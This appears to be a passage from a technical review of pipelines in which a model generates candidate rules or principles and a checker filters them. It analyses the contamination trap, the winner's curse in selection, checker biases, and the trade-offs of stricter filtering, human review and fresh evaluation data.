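p can fall as a pipeline runs, although the survivor formula treats it as fixed. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) models a loop in which a generator proposes candidates, a checker filters them, and the generator retrains on everything accepted so far.

Good candidates that are already in the collection add nothing, so only new ones count. Let M be the share of candidates that are good and new, and U the share that are bad. To keep bad candidates to a fraction f of new acceptances, the checker needs

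F ≤ TMf / (U(1 − f)).

In the example with 400 candidates, M starts at 0.1 and U at 0.9. If f is 10 percent, F can be at most 1.1 percent. Suppose M falls to 0.01 once the pipeline has most of the good rules, while U stays the same. F can then be at most 0.11 percent. If the checker's F were still 10 percent, 91 percent of newly accepted rules would be bad. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap.

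Retraining adds a second problem by favouring candidates that have already been accepted. In the simplest version of the model, each round multiplies an accepted candidate's probability relative to an undiscovered one by a constant. If the constant is 1.65, the accepted candidate gains a 150-fold advantage in ten rounds. A wrongly accepted rule gets the same boost as a good one, and a good rule that was equally likely at the start may never appear. The remedy in the model is to pull the generator back towards its original distribution each round, for example by mixing in original training data. This caps the advantage but leaves the bad rules in the collection.

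*NOVA* is a mathematical model that simplifies how neural networks learn. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a more hopeful result, that training with an unreliable checker shrinks the share of bad outputs whenever T exceeds F. The two results are compatible because *Rate or Fate?* counts all outputs, including repeats of known good answers, while the contamination trap concerns new discoveries. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the hopeful prediction using code tests that let some bugs through. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow, though close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

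None of the seven pipelines retrains its generator on the surviving rules, so the retraining problem applies to them only loosely. AutoSpec comes closest, since it starts each round from the rules it accepted in the previous one. But the trap can occur without retraining, and it could affect any pipeline that keeps running after it has found the easy rules.

### The winner's curse

Selection also inflates the scores of whatever it selects. Suppose 400 principles are all worthless, each right half the time, and the checker scores each one on 65 independent pairs of answers. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of √(0.25/65), or 6.2 percentage points. The best of the 400 scores will typically be about three standard deviations above the average, so the winner will appear to be right about 68 percent of the time, even though it will be right only 50 percent of the time on new pairs.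 Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it can occur without any training, when researchers try several prompts and report the best score.

The winner would appear to be right about 72 percent of the time with ten times as many candidates, or about 56 percent with ten times as many pairs instead. The curse is also weaker when many candidates are near-copies, because there are then fewer than 400 independent chances of a lucky score.

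Clifford and colleagues measured the effect in preference data. They built each list of 30 by adding one principle at a time, always the one that most improved the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. Choosing 30 principles this way from ICAI's pool of 100 means trying 2,565 lists on the same data. The table gives average accuracy over their 18 runs. The rows for single principles are averages of the figures they published for each run.

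| What was scored | Training pairs | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ICAI, majority vote | 69.5% | 60.7% |
| ICAI, model judge | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| ICAI, single principles | 71.5% | 59.6% |
| ICAI+, majority vote | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| ICAI+, model judge | 67.2% | 65.5% |
| ICAI+, single principles | 65.9% | 62.4% |

The accuracy of majority vote, the measure that guided the selection, fell much further on new pairs than the judge's did. Both used the same principles on the same pairs, so harder test pairs can't explain most of the drop. In a separate comparison, ranking ICAI's principles by their individual scores gave majority vote a lower accuracy than the one-at-a-time method on training pairs (66.8 percent against 70.5), but about the same accuracy on new pairs (62.7 against 61.5). The extra optimisation in the one-at-a-time method had therefore mostly fitted chance patterns in the training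 pairs.

Single ICAI principles lost about 12 points, while single ICAI+ principles lost less than four. This is probably because ICAI's principles applied to far fewer pairs, so a few lucky votes could give a principle a high score.

The winner's curse can grow when a system reuses the same test for many rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better, much as AutoSpec does. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. The final score on the selection examples was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 examples and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. In some loops that started from a competent instruction and used 16 examples, the reported gains were 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but accuracy on new examples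 fell by 2.2 points on the first task and did not change on the second.

AutoSpec's drop was smaller, about two points of F1 on unseen coding tasks and five on robot tasks. It learned from more examples than Hu and Tang's smallest sets, and its fixed vocabulary gives it fewer ways to fit noise.

A pipeline that keeps only its highest-scoring rules can choose good rules and still overstate their accuracy. Suppose 40 of the 400 principles are right 65 percent of the time and the rest are worthless. Almost all of the top few will come from those 40, but the top scorer will appear to be right about 78 percent of the time.

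### Which rules selection favours

**ICAI's net score favors rules that are often relevant.** It can rank a principle that is barely better than a coin toss above one that is rarely relevant but never wrong. The score also rewards near-copies. In one list that Clifford and colleagues ranked by this score, five of the top ten principles ask for specific or concrete details or examples.

**Filters may favour rules that are easy to check.** In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models judged one another's answers on mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They recognised correct answers more reliably on easy problems, but their ability to spot wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Applying this to rules is an inference, since the study tested only answers. If the same pattern holds, T, the share of good candidates a filter keeps, is higher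 for simple rules than for subtle ones. For example, if T were 0.95 for rules about formatting and 0.6 for rules about subtle manipulation, a filter given 20 good candidates of each kind would keep 19 about formatting and 12 about manipulation.

**A model that both writes and checks rules may favour principles phrased as it would phrase them.** This is also an inference, drawn from a result in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93 percent of the correct steps in its own answers but only 85 percent of the correct steps in GPT-5's. Clifford and colleagues found that a model agrees with its own earlier votes more often than with another model's, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it.

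A developer could measure the last two preferences by collecting rules that experts consider good, written by different authors on both easy and subtle topics, and comparing how many of each kind the checker passes.

### What the remedies cost in good rules

The following calculation shows the downside of stricter checks. As above, 40 of 400 principles are right 65 percent of the time, and the other 360 are right half the time. If a principle needs at least 38 correct votes out of 65 to pass, the pass rate is about 0.9 for the first group (T) and 0.1 for the second (F).

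| Requirement for passing | Good rules kept, of 40 | Bad rules kept, of 360 | Share of survivors that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 of 65 votes correct | 36 | 39 | 48% |
| 41 of 65 | 27 | 8 | 76% |
| 44 of 65 | 15 | 1 | 93% |
| 38 of 65, then 38 of 65 on new pairs | 32 | 4 | 88% |
| 152 of 260 | 40 | 1 | 97% |

Raising the threshold from 38 votes to 44 removes more bad rules but also loses another 21 good ones. A second test on new pairs removes bad rules almost as well and loses only four good ones. Quadrupling the number of pairs loses almost no good rules, but it requires many more labels. A rule relevant to 2 percent of comparisons would need 13,000 comparisons to collect 260 votes.

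Experiments confirm that strict acceptance tests can reject useful rewrites. Hu and Tang tried accepting a rewrite only if its improvement was statistically significant. On a question-classification task with small selection sets, one model lost 7.4 of the 13.7 points it would otherwise have gained, and another lost 12.3 of 14.0. Choosing a rewrite on half the examples and confirming it on the other half did no better overall than keeping the highest scorer, perhaps because each half was small.

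In Iyengar's data, a language model filtered an agent's repairs to real software. When the agent made one attempt per bug, the filter lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because it rejected about 23 percent of the correct repairs and there were no other repairs to replace them. Strict filtering helped only when the agent made several attempts. For safety rules, this suggests generating several versions of a rule for each hazard before applying a strict check. If a rare hazard has only one candidate rule, rejecting it leaves the hazard uncovered.

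Requiring a rule to pass more checks has the same drawback, and it helps less when the checks share errors. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), developers have to measure a checker's errors on the generator's mistakes, because a checker can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make.

**Fresh data for the final score** corrects the score without removing any rules. Hu and Tang found that using 64 examples never used for selection removed the average bias from a reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Setting examples aside leaves fewer for selection. On the question-classifying task, increasing the selection set from 16 examples to 256 raised one model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but on a set of mathematics problems a larger set made no clear difference.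 When there are too few labelled examples to set any aside, a statistical correction can help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) reports that such a correction cut the average error in the top model's score from 2.4 points to 0.7 across 14 benchmarks.

**A better generator** raises p, which increases the share of surviving rules that are good without a stricter check. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 in the original example raises that share from 50 to 69 percent. But Zhou and colleagues found that a better generator's mistakes are also harder to catch. If F rose from 0.1 to 0.225 as a result, the share would fall back to 50 percent.

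Iyengar found that the original unit tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31 percent of those written by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that, among programs that passed, those written by stronger models were less likely to be wrong. These findings can both be true because Iyengar measured how many wrong programs passed, while Stroebl and colleagues measured how many passing programs were wrong. If the weak model is right on 10 percent of attempts and the strong one on 90 percent, about 12 percent of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 3 percent of the strong model's.

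For checkers that give a score, much of the problem may come from the threshold. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two generators. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator to pass 90 percent of its right answers, only 9 models still passed more wrong answers from the stronger one. Developers should recalibrate the checker whenever they change the generator, or they may unknowingly lose good rules or admit bad ones.

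**Human review** can catch rules that fit the data for the wrong reasons. A reviewer would probably remove ICAI's principle that favours redundant information, which would improve a rule set meant to guide an AI system but make one meant to describe people's preferences less accurate. A reviewer who mistakenly rejected a tenth of the good rules would remove about four of the 36 in the original example. Reviewers who see only the surviving rules also can't recover good ones that the checker discarded. Reading a sample of the rejected rules would show roughly how many good rules the checker discarded.

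Experts can also contribute before the check, by adding candidates from outside the generator's initial range or directing it towards neglected hazards. This raises the number of good candidates without discarding any. In the model by Avestimehr and colleagues, a generator that never leaves its initial range can't find anything outside it, however good the checker is.
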